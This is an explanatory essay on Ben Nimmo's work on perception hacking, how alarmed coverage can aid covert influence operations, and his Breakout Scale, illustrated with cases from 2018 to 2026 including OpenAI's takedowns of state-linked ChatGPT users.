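# Ben Nimmo on perception hacking and the risk of overstating influence operations

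## What perception hacking means and where the term came from

Ben Nimmo investigates covert influence operations, campaigns in which people hide who they are to manipulate public debate. He has done this at research groups, at Facebook and, since February 2024, at OpenAI. For much of that time he has argued that many such operations are weaker than they look, that the people running them have reasons to hide this, and that alarmed coverage can give them influence they could not have won alone. Perception hacking is a tactic in which operators deliberately exploit the public's fear of manipulation to seem more powerful than they are.

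According to DemTech's *Ben Nimmo*, a biography on the site of an Oxford research programme, Nimmo was a journalist from 2004 to 2011, partly as EU and NATO correspondent for the German Press Agency. He then worked as a NATO press officer until 2014 and at the Institute for Statecraft in London in 2015 and 2016. At the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, he co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), which traces disinformation through evidence that anyone can find online. He later became the first director of investigations at Graphika, a firm that analyses social media. There, before the 2020 US election, he developed the Breakout Scale, his measure of an operation's impact. He went on to lead threat intelligence at Facebook's parent company, now called Meta, before OpenAI hired him. The Washington Post's *Meet the Russian troll hunter who doesn’t trust kettles in US hotels*,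 a profile from the 2024 campaign, reports that many observers saw the hire as OpenAI's attempt to avoid the missteps social media companies had made in earlier elections.

### The definitions

Facebook's security staff defined influence operations in the company's May 2021 *Threat Report* as "coordinated efforts to manipulate or corrupt public debate for a strategic goal." Under this definition, the content can be true and the people behind it can be domestic. Facebook listed governments, commercial firms, politicians and fringe political groups among those responsible. An operation is covert when its operators conceal their identity. Between 2017 and May 2021, Facebook removed more than 150 covert operations under its rule against "coordinated inauthentic behavior." The rule applies when operations use fake accounts to mislead people about who is speaking, regardless of what the accounts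 post.

Nathaniel Gleicher, then Facebook's head of security policy, had defined perception hacking seven months earlier, a week before the 2020 presidential election. In *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior*, Gleicher (2020) called it "an attempt to weaponize uncertainty to sow distrust and division." That phrase alone would fit much ordinary propaganda, but in the preceding sentence he specifies that operators play on a general expectation of widespread interference to seem more effective than they are. The tactic therefore needs an open or implied claim about the operation's own power and an audience already primed to believe it.

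The term is Facebook's, and the company adopted it before Nimmo worked there. Axios' *Facebook warns of "perception hacks" undermining trust in democracy* introduced it as the company's own term on 27 October 2020. The idea dates back to at least November 2018, when Gleicher wrote that trolls have an incentive to exaggerate their reach and credited the point to "multiple independent experts" without naming any. He returned to the idea in June 2019 at a DFRLab conference in London. The lab's summary of his remarks, *360/OS 2019*, used the label "disinformation about disinformation".

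Gleicher also described a problem for his own team in that talk. Whenever Facebook announced that it had removed a network, far more people would hear the news than had seen the network's posts, and the news could spread new falsehoods about what had happened. His example was a website from the last days before the 2018 midterm elections. Facebook's May 2021 report later listed perception hacking among the trends in influence operations.

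In his 2020 post, Gleicher defined the term and also judged the campaigns, calling them "small and ineffective" and urging readers not to "take the bait" by overstating them. Facebook had an interest in that conclusion, since the campaigns had run on its platforms. Readers can accept that operators exaggerate their power and still want evidence, case by case, of how much power they had.

### The website of November 2018

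On 2 November 2018, four days before the US midterms, someone registered the web address usaira.ru in the name of a Russian company, Azimut LLC. Azimut was familiar to people who had followed the investigation of Russian interference in the 2016 election, because prosecutors under special counsel Robert Mueller had accused it of moving money to the Internet Research Agency, the St Petersburg "troll farm" that targeted US voters from 2014 on.

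On a weekend before the midterm elections, a Twitter account with a green troll as its profile picture began messaging American reporters. According to ThinkProgress' *Russian trolling ahead of the midterm elections*, the account told the outlet's reporter that Russians were still controlling the election and that nobody, including Mueller, could stop them. The message linked to a single-page website headed "Internet Research Agency American Department", which showed rotating photographs of Donald Trump, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama above a countdown clock. The people behind the site claimed to have thousands of accounts on Facebook, Twitter and Reddit and, in capital letters, to control the systems that collect and count votes.

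The same people wrote to a CNN reporter, who at first saw little to report beyond "a random, anonymous website making wild claims". That judgement held for about two days, according to *A last minute election surprise, claiming to be from Russia*, local station KBZK's version of the CNN story.

On Sunday 4 November, the FBI told Facebook about accounts it believed had foreign links. On Monday night Facebook announced that it had blocked them, but did not name them. Outside the FBI and Facebook, only the people who ran the accounts should have known which ones had been blocked. On Tuesday night, as results came in, the people behind the website posted a list of Instagram accounts that they said were theirs, and the list was right. Facebook had already blocked most of the accounts on it and now blocked the rest. The website also claimed that Facebook and the intelligence agencies had found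 only "1/25 of the whole picture", which The Washington Times (2018) repeated the next day. Facebook had announced about a hundred accounts, so that fraction would imply a total of at least 2,500.

A true, checkable list thus served as the proof for a much larger claim that nobody could verify. The list showed that the people who wrote it had some connection to the accounts, and even that Facebook's first sweep had missed a few. It was not evidence of thousands more accounts, and it had nothing to do with voting machines.

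Facebook's own count, published a week after the vote in *More Information About Last Week's Takedowns* (Gleicher, 2018), was 36 Facebook accounts, six Pages and 99 Instagram accounts. About 1.25 million people followed at least one of the Instagram accounts, just over 600,000 of them in the United States. The Facebook Pages were almost entirely in French and had about 60 American followers. Their owners had spent about $4,500 on advertising, none of it shown in the United States. Gleicher said only that the Internet Research Agency might have been responsible, and he judged that the people behind the website had probably exaggerated.

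Before that announcement, Facebook gave the names of the Instagram accounts to DFRLab, where Nimmo then worked. For *#TrollTracker*, Nimmo, Bajnoczki and colleagues (2018) could study only cached copies and posts that other users had shared, because the accounts themselves were gone. They found accounts posing as conservatives and as liberals, and pushing opposite lines on guns, abortion and Trump. Some reused memes that still bore the watermarks of known Internet Research Agency accounts. Others made mistakes with "a" and "the" that Russian speakers often make in English, such as "have a courage". The team treated these as points of resemblance, not as proof of who was responsible.

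The celebrity pages were new. One account devoted to the comedian John Oliver had more than 95,000 followers, and one for the conservative commentator Tomi Lahren had almost 15,000. Fan pages for Jennifer Lawrence and Kid Rock had far fewer, and their surviving posts had no political content. DFRLab thought the operation was still building an audience and might later have turned to harder political material. CNN, which also looked at archived versions, found nothing explicitly about the midterms, though it could not see every post.

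Nimmo and his colleagues took the network seriously. They judged its content, if anything, more divisive than that of earlier Russian operations, and thought some of its celebrity pages had attracted an audience. But the operation was still gathering fans for a comedian and was far from deciding elections. The team also advised caution about the website's claim of ownership. Nimmo had been just as wary of a video that surfaced shortly before the website, telling ThinkProgress that it looked "very, very suspect." In the video, a supposed defector from the troll farm said he had taken documents about its plans for 2018.

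Gleicher's 2020 explanation, that operators turn to bluff as it gets harder to stay hidden, fits this case only loosely. Whoever built the website registered it two days before the FBI's tip and approached reporters before Facebook had blocked anything. Perhaps they had learned from earlier removals, or perhaps frightening people had been part of the plan from the start. Nimmo had suggested a motive of the second kind on 1 November, when he said in a remark published by the Atlantic Council (2018) that it suited the Kremlin's narrative to portray American democracy as "dysfunctional and failing". Even a false claim to have stolen an election serves that purpose.

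By DFRLab's later account, the American press treated the website with appropriate scepticism.

### The Iranian emails of October 2020

Two years later, the bluff was about hacking. In October 2020, tens of thousands of registered Democrats received emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right American group. The senders threatened to hurt them unless they changed their party registration and voted for Trump. PolitiFact reported that the senders also claimed they would know how each person had voted. American officials publicly blamed Iran on 21 October, a day after the emails became news.

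The fullest account is an indictment of two Iranian contractors, summarised in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Iranian Nationals Charged for Cyber-Enabled Disinformation and Threat Campaign*. No court has tested the allegations. Prosecutors say that the group probed about eleven state voter websites, got into one through a badly configured computer, and downloaded information on more than 100,000 voters. The group then made a video with the Proud Boys' logo that seemed to show a hacker breaking into state voter sites and using stolen details to produce fraudulent absentee ballots through the federal programme for military and overseas voters. The group had simulated the break-ins on its own server, using the real stolen data. The federal programme could not have been abused in the way the video implied. The group sent the video to Republican members of Congress, Trump campaign staff,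 White House advisers and journalists, with a message accusing the Democratic Party of planning to exploit the supposed weakness.

The same campaign had little presence on Facebook. Gleicher reported a single fake account, created that month, that had tried to spread the claims. Investigators followed it to a mostly dormant Iranian network whose Pages had about 120 followers and whose Instagram accounts had about 700.

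As in 2018, the operators built a large falsehood on a small truth. They had stolen voter data, which helped them make a fake theft of votes look plausible. The people behind the 2018 website had claimed to be Russian trolls and wanted the credit, while the Iranians hid behind an American group and let it look powerful. The case still fits Gleicher's definition, because the operators pretended to have a capability they lacked and relied on voters who already half expected the election to be hacked. The threats of violence, however, were voter intimidation, and could have frightened people who had never thought about ballot security.

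### Why defenders have to prove a negative

Suppose an operator announces that he has 2,500 hidden accounts, and the platform searches and finds 100. One would expect that result if he had only 100 accounts, or if he had 2,500 and was good at hiding them. Further searches that find nothing make a large hidden network less likely, but only slowly, and they never rule it out. Meanwhile, any new account the platform finds seems to confirm the claim. The website's creators exploited this with their "1/25", which presented the accounts Facebook had found as a small fraction of the total.

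Honest officials are at a further disadvantage because they hedge. In a joint statement that Fogel (2018) reproduced in *Document* on election day, the US intelligence, homeland security and justice agencies reported "no indication of compromise" of election infrastructure that would stop people voting or change the count. Careful investigators could not have said more that morning, but the statement sounds weaker than "we control the voting and counting systems". The agencies also warned that foreign actors might be "lying about their own interference activities", which gave readers who saw the warning a reason to doubt the website before its list of accounts appeared.

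The bluff also took less effort to make than to investigate. It required a domain name, one web page and some direct messages. The FBI, Facebook's investigators and an outside research lab spent a week on it, and at the end Gleicher could say only that the claims appeared to be exaggerated.

Specific claims are easier to rebut than vague ones such as "thousands of accounts", which give defenders no details to disprove. Election officials could explain that the absentee-ballot trick in the Iranian video would not work. They could also explain that much of the voter information in such emails is public record, so knowing a voter's party does not prove that the sender hacked anything. But some of the data in this case was stolen, so officials could be right that the trick would not work and still go too far in dismissing the hack.

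### What the term leaves out

Ordinary false stories are about events or other people, such as a massacre that never happened or a candidate's health, while perception hacking is about the manipulators' own reach or abilities. One piece of content can do both. The Iranian video slandered the Democratic Party and also faked a hack, but only the faked hack counts as perception hacking.

Failure alone does not make an operation a perception hack. The day Gleicher defined the term, he also announced the removal of a network run from Mexico and Venezuela, whose 22 Instagram accounts had about 54,500 followers, roughly half of them American. Its operators posted memes in English and Spanish and tried to pass as Americans who supported various causes. They made no claims about their power and presumably wanted to go unnoticed. The accounts that Facebook blocked in November 2018 were similar, and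 the perception hack in that episode was the website that somebody built around them.

An operator who exaggerates his results to the superior or client who funds his work looks from outside as if he is perception hacking. But he is trying to fool the funder, and he can succeed without the public ever hearing his claims.

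## How alarmed coverage can help an influence operation

Fooling the public and fooling a client are separate deceptions, but one alarmed news story can serve both. Readers come away thinking that an operation is everywhere, and the operators can show the story to whoever pays them. Nimmo's case against such coverage has four steps:

1. Operators gain from seeming powerful, whether or not they are.
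2. Alarmed coverage gives them an audience and a credibility that they could not win alone.
3. Public belief in widespread manipulation does harm in itself, even where little manipulation is going on.
4. People who report on an operation should therefore take as much care over what it achieved as over what its operators wanted.

This layout is a reconstruction, and Nimmo's own words cover only parts of it. The first step is Gleicher's point about perception hacking. Nimmo gave a premise for the second in a May 2024 NPR interview, which Michigan Public published as *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations*. He said operators can generate content but will struggle without "the distribution systems to land it in front of people." It seems to follow that a news outlet repeating their material gives them distribution, though he did not say so. His 2018 remark about the Kremlin's interest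 in making American democracy look broken comes close to the third. He follows the fourth in practice. In the same interview, he described the operators' new AI tools and added that they still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it."

### Contractors and their clients

The Social Design Agency, a Moscow firm that works for the Kremlin, had commercial reasons to look strong. It is one of the main organizations behind Doppelgänger, a campaign begun in 2022 that uses copies of established news sites to weaken foreign support for Ukraine. In September 2024, Süddeutsche Zeitung, Delfi Estonia and partner outlets began reporting on thousands of the agency's leaked files.

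Laine and Morozova (2024) described a video in the files that is styled as a film trailer. The agency's head, Ilya Gambashidze, takes off his sunglasses and sits down at a computer, wearing a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops", while text on the screen advertises "300 media outlets, 20 think tanks". In one leaked report, the agency claimed to have produced 33.9 million social media comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. Even if the number is right, it counts every comment, whether or not anyone read it or changed their vote because of it.

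Thomas Rid, a professor of strategic studies at Johns Hopkins University, read the files and argued in a 2024 *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", that the agency misled its own backers as well as foreigners. In *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025) worked through more than 3,000 of the documents at Lund University in Sweden and concluded that some Western analysts had overestimated the campaign's impact. They also found that countermeasures had not worked as intended, because the agency had exploited them to strengthen its position.

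A likely reason is that a client in Moscow has few ways to check what Germans or Americans see online. A sanctions notice or a newspaper exposé gives the client evidence from its opponents that the work is hurting them, and the client may well trust that more than the agency's own figures. This is awkward for investigators such as Nimmo, whose own reports are part of the publicity.

Other readers of the leak were less dismissive. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) stressed the agency's use of Meta's advertising system. Ads reach people even if nobody shares them, so a contractor can exaggerate wildly to his client and still have a real audience.

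### What coverage adds

In 2019, Gleicher worried that more people would hear about a removed network than had ever seen its posts. His concern was audience size, but most stories about a removed network tell readers that its posts were fake, and a reader who sees a lie with a warning attached is of little use to the operation. Similarly, OpenAI noticed in 2024 that some of the little genuine engagement operators got came from users calling out their posts as fake.

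Coverage can do more for the operators' reputation than for their stories. A reader may reject a particular forgery and still conclude that Russian trolls are behind half of what appears online. Inflated numbers feed that impression. CEPA, a Washington think tank, published an article that described two invented social media users as the work of the Social Design Agency, "just two of 33.9 million social media comments fabricated" in early 2024. What had been a contractor's boast to his client was now a fact in a Western policy journal. (Sceptical handling is possible. When the Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026* translated a later planning file from the same agency, it came with a warning that the figures were unverified self-reporting.)

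Rid thinks the fear also draws in money and new operators. On a podcast from Lawfare, a site about law and national security, he argued that a shared belief in a huge threat helps to produce a real one. In his view, Chinese, Iranian and Russian contractors enter the business because everyone believes it matters. This is plausible and fits the evidence about one agency in the leaked files. But confirming it would require knowing why clients in several countries decided to pay, and a contractor's own paperwork is weak evidence of their reasons.

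### Experiments on the fear of manipulation

The claim that fear does harm by itself is easier to test, because researchers can mildly alarm people and measure what changes. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2024) did this in *Negative Downstream Effects of Alarmist Disinformation Discourse*, randomly assigning 1,790 American adults to three groups in May 2022. One group read a mock news article that warned of disinformation in alarmist terms. Another read an article that cited the same research but added studies showing that false stories have limited reach and limited effects. The control group read nothing. All three groups then answered questions on seven-point scales.

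The alarmist article raised the perceived threat by 0.17 points over the control group, whose average was already 5.6. It also lowered satisfaction with American democracy by 0.19 points and raised support for restricting online speech by the same amount. These shifts are small. The drop in satisfaction is about a ninth of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely answers spread, and it only just reached statistical significance (p = .041). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch asked for further checks on that result. They found no effect on people's willingness to accept election results or on their support for democracy as a system.

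The balanced article did better, reducing the perceived threat by 0.81 points without changing satisfaction.

Newer research gives less reason for that hope. Chloe Mortenson, Erik Nisbet and R. Kelly Garrett published two studies in 2026, and Northwestern University's *New Research Shows Perceptions of Online Misinformation May Undermine Satisfaction with Democracy* briefly summarizes them. In the first, they followed 672 Americans through eight surveys around the 2020 election. When people came to see misinformation as more widespread, or as more persuasive to others, their satisfaction with democracy tended to fall. The cause could run the other way, since people who become less satisfied with democracy may start to see misinformation as more widespread.

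Their second study was an experiment with 2,177 adults shortly before the 2022 midterms. Participants who saw an infographic presenting election misinformation as widespread reported satisfaction 0.26 points lower than people who saw nothing. Satisfaction was 0.38 points lower among those who saw one presenting it as both rare and unpersuasive, while an infographic that called it rare but persuasive had no clear effect. The differences between the messages were too small to be reliable, but reassurance had not helped. Participants also rated the reassuring infographic as less credible than the others, so perhaps they did not believe it. It's also possible that any mention of the subject makes Americans less satisfied with their democracy.

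The effect may not appear at all outside the United States. In *Too Much Alarmism?*, Eberl, Heřmanová and colleagues tested alarmist, balanced and reassuring messages on about 2,300 people in each of Austria and the Czech Republic. In their preliminary results, the alarmist messages heightened the sense of threat and increased polarisation compared with the other messages, but no message changed satisfaction with democracy.

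Alarmed coverage seems to make people more afraid. Where researchers have found that it also damages people's view of democracy, the effect is small, and none of these experiments shows how long it lasts. They also didn't test the situation Gleicher had in mind, in which a foreign operator boasts of his own power. It also matters whether the fear is accurate. If foreigners really had rigged an election, citizens ought to be less satisfied with how their democracy was working, and the journalist who told them would not be at fault.

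The 2022 infographic experiment challenges Nimmo's argument more than the other results do. If a calm, accurate account of a failed operation also lowers satisfaction, better wording will not remove the harm. Publishing less often might, but then fewer people would know what to look for.

### The data-centre posts of 2026

A recent case shows how much the wording can matter, and who else may have an interest in it. In June 2026 OpenAI published *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, an account of two groups of ChatGPT users, probably in China, whose accounts it had banned. Nimmo's name is not on it.

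The first group had posed as Americans and posted comments and images on X blaming AI data centres for rising electricity bills. OpenAI thought they probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. Much of their material was real. They asked ChatGPT for comic strips about a grid operator's auction prices, based on reporting from a legitimate regional newspaper, and their posts linked to genuine news stories. The second group produced cartoons and comments against American tariffs and technology policy. OpenAI connected it to fake accounts whose supposed owners falsely complained that someone had stolen their ChatGPT data.

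OpenAI found no sign that the data-centre posts had spread meaningfully beyond the operators' own activity. Most of the second group's posts drew little or no visible engagement, and OpenAI put that campaign in the lowest category of Nimmo's Breakout Scale. OpenAI wrote in its announcement that the targeting was significant "not because the operation appears to have shifted public opinion" but because it showed Chinese operators trying out arguments against AI infrastructure.

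That is a careful statement of impact, though OpenAI gave no totals for views or engagement that outsiders could check. The title is less careful, because it identifies the operators' targets but omits that almost nobody noticed the operation. A newspaper that shortened the story further, to say that China was turning Americans against data centres, would credit the operators with a success for which OpenAI had found no evidence.

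OpenAI also has a stake in this debate. It depends on data centres, described them in the same announcement as a foundation of American technological leadership, and was itself attacked by some of the fake accounts. Many Americans worry about their electricity bills without having been influenced by China. Overstating the operation would make them look as if they had been fooled, which would suit companies that want to build data centres. OpenAI did call the debate legitimate and the concerns pre-existing. Still, readers have reason to separate its evidence about the accounts, which only OpenAI could have gathered, from its interpretation of what they mean.

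### The risk of complacency

This caution also carries a risk, because people who keep hearing that operations fail may stop caring, and platforms may stop paying investigators to look for them. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's results give some support to this worry, since their balanced article lowered the perceived threat nearly five times as much as the alarmist one raised it. They did not test whether readers who felt less threatened were also less watchful.

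Some operations do reach many people. In *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (2026), Appel, Kim and colleagues, including Nimmo, studied 49 networks that Meta had removed. They used Meta's records of which posts had appeared on users' screens, whereas earlier researchers mostly had to estimate exposure from follower counts and similar signs. Between June 2020 and February 2021, the networks reached at least 37 million adult Facebook users in the United States, about 15% of those active, and 3 million on Instagram, about 2%. The true totals are probably higher, because Meta may have missed some networks and did not keep all the data on others.

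Thirty-six of these 49 networks seem to have used politics to attract clicks and make money, and were not influence operations in the strict sense. The other 13 were coordinated political efforts, and 15.3 million Facebook users saw their posts. Of those users, 13.4 million saw posts from a single network, run by Rally Forge, an American marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA. The network's own accounts reached only 1.3 million people, and nearly everyone else saw its posts because ordinary users reshared them. Eight of the 49 networks reached fewer than 1,000 Facebook users each.

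The Instagram figures fit poorly with Facebook's earlier account of these campaigns. One network, run from Mexico and Venezuela, accounted for 95% of the Instagram users reached. Gleicher called such campaigns "small and ineffective" on the day he announced that network's removal. About 2.8 million American adults saw its posts, roughly fifty times as many people as followed its accounts.

Calling the operations small was wrong in that case, though calling them ineffective may have been right. Among study participants who saw any posts from the 49 networks in the last weeks before the election, those posts averaged 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Appel and colleagues also looked for links between exposure and people's beliefs, but only two networks, both commercial, had reached enough participants to analyse. People who had seen those networks' posts were worse at telling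 true news from false. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for people's prior characteristics, and they warned against taking the result as evidence that the posts had an effect or that they had none.

Averages can also hide the people most at risk. *Misunderstanding the Harms of Online Misinformation*, a review of behavioural research, found that exposure to false and inflammatory content is low overall and concentrated in a narrow fringe who seek it out. The reviewers cautioned that harms may be worse outside the United States and Western Europe, where data are scarce. An operator who fails online can also try other methods. VSquare, an investigative site, reported that newly leaked files tied the Social Design Agency to a provocation for which a Serbian court had convicted three men. Reporters who had dismissed the agency as a producer of unread comments would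 have had little reason to look for that link.

Nimmo anticipated the objection, saying in the May 2024 interview that it was "not the time for complacency" and that operations which had failed for years "can suddenly break out if nobody's looking for them." Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation he investigated at DFRLab and then at Graphika, fits that description. It began in early 2014, and by April 2020 investigators had traced its posts to more than 300 platforms and forums, as Graphika's *The Techniques* recounts. It specialised in forged documents, which were often badly made. In one letter, for example, the forgers misspelled the name of the Spanish foreign minister who had supposedly signed it. The operators used most accounts only once to avoid detection, and abandoned one on a German forum after seven minutes. Each new post therefore started with no audience, and hardly any attracted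 one.

Publicity appears to have hurt these operators. In Graphika's *Lessons Learned and Questions Unanswered*, Nimmo and his colleagues suggested that repeated exposure might have caused steep drops in the operation's output in July 2019 and January 2020. A secretive operation has more to lose from exposure than a contractor looking for clients, so the effect of coverage probably depends on who is paying for the operation and why.

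In October 2019 someone posted leaked documents from trade talks between Britain and the United States on Reddit, where they attracted little notice. On 27 November, during a general election campaign, the opposition Labour Party presented them as proof that the Conservatives planned to put the National Health Service up for sale, The Moscow Times (2019) reported. In *UK Trade Leaks*, Nimmo (2019) found that the way the documents had spread was too similar to Secondary Infektion to be a coincidence, but not similar enough to prove who was responsible. He allowed that someone might have been imitating it. He was firmer in an interview for the BBC's *General election 2019*, calling the methods "absolutely identical".

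The episode bears out only part of Nimmo's warning. An operation with years of failure behind it did break out once it had real documents and a major party willing to use them. But the leak reached the centre of a national campaign even though people had been looking and DFRLab had exposed Secondary Infektion that June. Nimmo published his findings on 2 December, five days after Labour had presented the documents. On 6 December, six days before the vote, Reddit banned 61 accounts, twelve of which had helped to spread the leak (Nimmo, 2019, *UK Trade Leaks and Secondary Infektion*).

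## Measuring impact with the Breakout Scale

The trade leak clearly reached a large audience once the leader of the opposition had presented it. Investigators have much less evidence about most operations. They rarely know the operators' goals, and they cannot survey the people who saw the posts. Even the operators struggle to measure their results, according to *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), because many things shape opinion at once and opinions change over time. Intelligence agencies have used this uncertainty to inflate their achievements for bureaucratic gain, much as the Social Design Agency did for its client.

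Investigators have tended to report whatever they could count, such as followers, reactions or the famous people who shared a post. These figures describe one platform at a time, so they do not help much in comparing a Facebook page with 10,000 followers to a forged letter on 300 forums.

In September 2020, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published Nimmo's *The Breakout Scale*, which proposed a common measure of impact. He wanted investigators to rate an operation as they uncovered it, using evidence that others could check. He revised the scale two years later in an essay for Jackson, Smith and colleagues' (2022) collection of advice for investigators.

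Nimmo wrote in the essay that people want to know whether an operation was "an existential threat to democracy" or a flop. He asked investigators to give a category whenever they published, partly so that peers could challenge it and partly to avoid pushing an operation into a higher category through careless reporting. An operator's boasts do not count towards the rating. The Social Design Agency's 33.9 million comments, for example, would not raise its category unless someone could show that separate groups of real people had seen them.

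### Two questions and six categories

The scale rates an operation by how many communities are exposed to its content and how many platforms carry it. A community is a group of like-minded people who get news or other content from a common source, such as a Facebook group or the readers of a local newspaper. Nimmo uses "platform" more broadly than usual, to include newspapers, broadcasters and the public statements of celebrities. The scale has six categories, an idea he borrowed from the system for rating tropical storms.

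| Category | What puts an operation there | An example from Nimmo |
|---|---|---|
| One | One platform and one community | Twitter bots that repost each other while other users ignore them |
| Two | One community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform | Internet Research Agency memes of October 2019, which reached both Black Lives Matter and gun-rights supporters but stayed on Instagram |
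| Three | Several social media platforms and several communities | Spamouflage, a pro-Chinese operation, when influencers in Hong Kong, Pakistan, Britain and Venezuela picked up its content in late 2020 |
| Four | Mainstream media amplify it | A 2017 *Los Angeles Times* article that embedded two tweets by Internet Research Agency trolls |
| Five | Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it | The musician Roger Waters repeating a false claim about the White Helmets, a Syrian rescue group |
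| Six | It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence | Pakistan's government summoning the Swiss ambassador over an event run by an operation known as Indian Chronicles |

The 2020 wording of Category Six requires only one of three triggers, so read literally it would give the top rating to a call for violence that nobody read. In the 2022 essay, Nimmo instead required a direct effect on the real world, legislation, policymaking or diplomacy, or a credible risk of one. A risk is credible only if the operators show intent and "apparent ability" in specific detail, which excludes generic threats and the cruder bluffs. But a good bluff is designed to create apparent ability, and the Iranians who faked a break-in with real stolen voter data might have passed the test for a day or two.

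Operators have little control over whether an operation reaches the upper categories, because that depends on what journalists, celebrities and politicians do. A newspaper exposes the material to readers who may not use social media, and if the paper reports it uncritically, that lends it credibility. Nimmo ranks celebrities above newspapers because many outlets are likely to cover a false story at once when a candidate repeats it, and because a pop star can carry it to people who don't follow the news.

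One person's decision can therefore move an operation far up the scale. Nimmo put in Category Two a Spamouflage video from November 2020 whose only visible supporters on Twitter were a cluster of probably automated accounts with cartoon cats as profile pictures. Another of the operation's videos, about the pandemic in the United States, reached Category Five because Venezuela's foreign minister retweeted it to 1.7 million followers. Nimmo rates a long campaign as a series of moments, so he describes Spamouflage as a Category Two operation with occasional jumps to Five. A headline could accurately cite either category, but neither alone would describe the campaign fairly.

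Nimmo is less clear about whether sceptical journalism counts towards Category Four. His 2022 definition refers to uncritical reporting, but he adds that a report can count without endorsing the operation's claims, because it still brings them to new audiences. Sceptical coverage of the fake troll website of 2018 would therefore place it in Category Four under his added comment, but not under the definition's reference to uncritical reporting.

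Nimmo also wanted the categories to guide decisions about publicity. Investigators may do better to keep watching a Category One or Two operation until they are confident who is behind it. For Category Three, he suggested first telling the platforms but not the public, since a news story might turn the operation into a Category Four. Operations in Categories Five and Six are more likely to merit immediate exposure. OpenAI does not strictly follow this guidance. In June 2026 it publicised the Chinese campaign against American tariffs despite its Category One rating. OpenAI justified the attention on the grounds that the campaign had targeted OpenAI itself, a private company in a strategically important industry.

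### How Stop News moved down a category

A Russian operation that OpenAI named Stop News shows how an investigator can follow the rules and still get the rating wrong. OpenAI banned the operators' ChatGPT accounts in 2024. It thought their activity looked like the work of a marketing firm. The operators had used ChatGPT to write short comments for X and articles for websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain, and OpenAI's image generator to make brightly coloured cartoons.

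Few people noticed Stop News. Most of its X accounts had fewer than 100 followers, and Meta counted 2,100 followers for its Facebook and Instagram accounts combined. Those figures would put the operation in Category Two, because it was on several platforms but had not broken out on any of them.

But a Yorkshire church, a Welsh school and a group of Californian chambers of commerce all had notices on their websites announcing "information partnerships" with the fake news outlets. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2024) treated these partners as real people in different settings who were engaging with the operation, and rated the operation Category Three. OpenAI said it did not know how the partnerships had come about.

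The operators came back, and a year later OpenAI published new figures in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025). The main X account for the African news brand had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts appeared to have more than four retweets. The operators had also opened TikTok and YouTube channels with an AI-generated newsreader, each with about 1,900 followers. The 56 TikTok videos had 5,855 likes in total, about 105 each, and between 87 and 63,300 views each. The 50 YouTube videos had about 255,000 views, an average of 5,100. OpenAI found no evidence that anyone had reshared the YouTube videos or that the media had cited them.

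Meanwhile, VIGINUM, the French government agency that monitors foreign digital interference, and other researchers had looked into the partnerships and concluded that they were probably fictional. The operators seemed to have exploited technical flaws in the partners' websites to add the notices without the administrators' knowledge. OpenAI lowered its rating to Category Two.

The rating went down even though the new report listed far more views than the old one. This fits the scale, because a quarter of a million YouTube views do not raise an operation's rating without signs that it has reached another community. A few web pages, which the operators had probably written themselves, had raised the rating more than all their videos.

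This probably wasn't perception hacking in the strict sense, because the operators didn't publicly boast about their power. They may have just wanted their websites to look respectable, or to impress a client. But the result was similar, since a false sign of success led a careful investigator to overrate them for a year. An email to the Welsh school might have exposed the forgery. To its credit, OpenAI had explained the basis for its first rating, so other people knew what to check, and it corrected the rating publicly. Nimmo had written in 2022 that investigators should recalculate when new data emerge.

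The scale works better for cruder forms of fake popularity. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the AI company Anthropic described a commercial platform, linked to an Istanbul technology firm, that ran about a thousand fake X accounts aimed at Malaysia. Users could set how many artificial views each target should receive, and one request was for a million views for the prime minister's account. The platform's dashboards recorded engagement in the millions, but Anthropic could not verify those numbers. It put the operation in Category Two because it found no sign that the content had reached authentic communities.

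### A borderline Category Three

In August 2026, OpenAI assessed a less clear case. It had banned ChatGPT accounts, very likely run from Russia, that promoted the International Burke Institute, a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. The institute's website listed Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts and published a "sovereignty index" favorable to Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere. One study of migration policy was attributed to an Australian professor of food science.

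Reporters also found problems with the institute's list of experts, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounted in *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content*. Susan Ariel Aaronson of George Washington University, who was on the list, said she had no connection with the institute, and others listed had died before it was founded. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank and said that other people's use of its publications did not prove coordination or a common purpose.

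OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) placed the operation "at the lower end of Category Three". Typical social media posts had few views, and the institute's official accounts had few subscribers. The operation's Telegram channels did better, generally with 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. One of the banned users had made logos for a dozen such channels, aimed at Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey.

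Whether that counts as a breakout depends on who the followers were. In his 2022 essay, Nimmo put a partisan Facebook page with thousands of followers in Category One if they already agreed with it and the content went no further. A Telegram channel that attacks Ukraine could have 20,000 followers who already agree with it, and some might be fake. The argument for the higher rating is that channels for five countries probably reached more than one community, and that a few real people in Israel seem to have represented the institute at conferences. OpenAI could not establish how those people were connected to the operators in Russia. Category Two would have been defensible. OpenAI added "the lower end" as a hedge, since the scale has no half-steps.

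OpenAI considered the operation more significant for what its operators had built than for its audience. Jessica Brandt, a former director of the US government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, agreed, and added in *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* that Meta had found attempts to place fabricated papers by fictitious authors on real academic hosting sites. The Breakout Scale doesn't measure that kind of preparation, so a fake institute that took a year to build rates no higher for that work until people outside its circle start reading its output.

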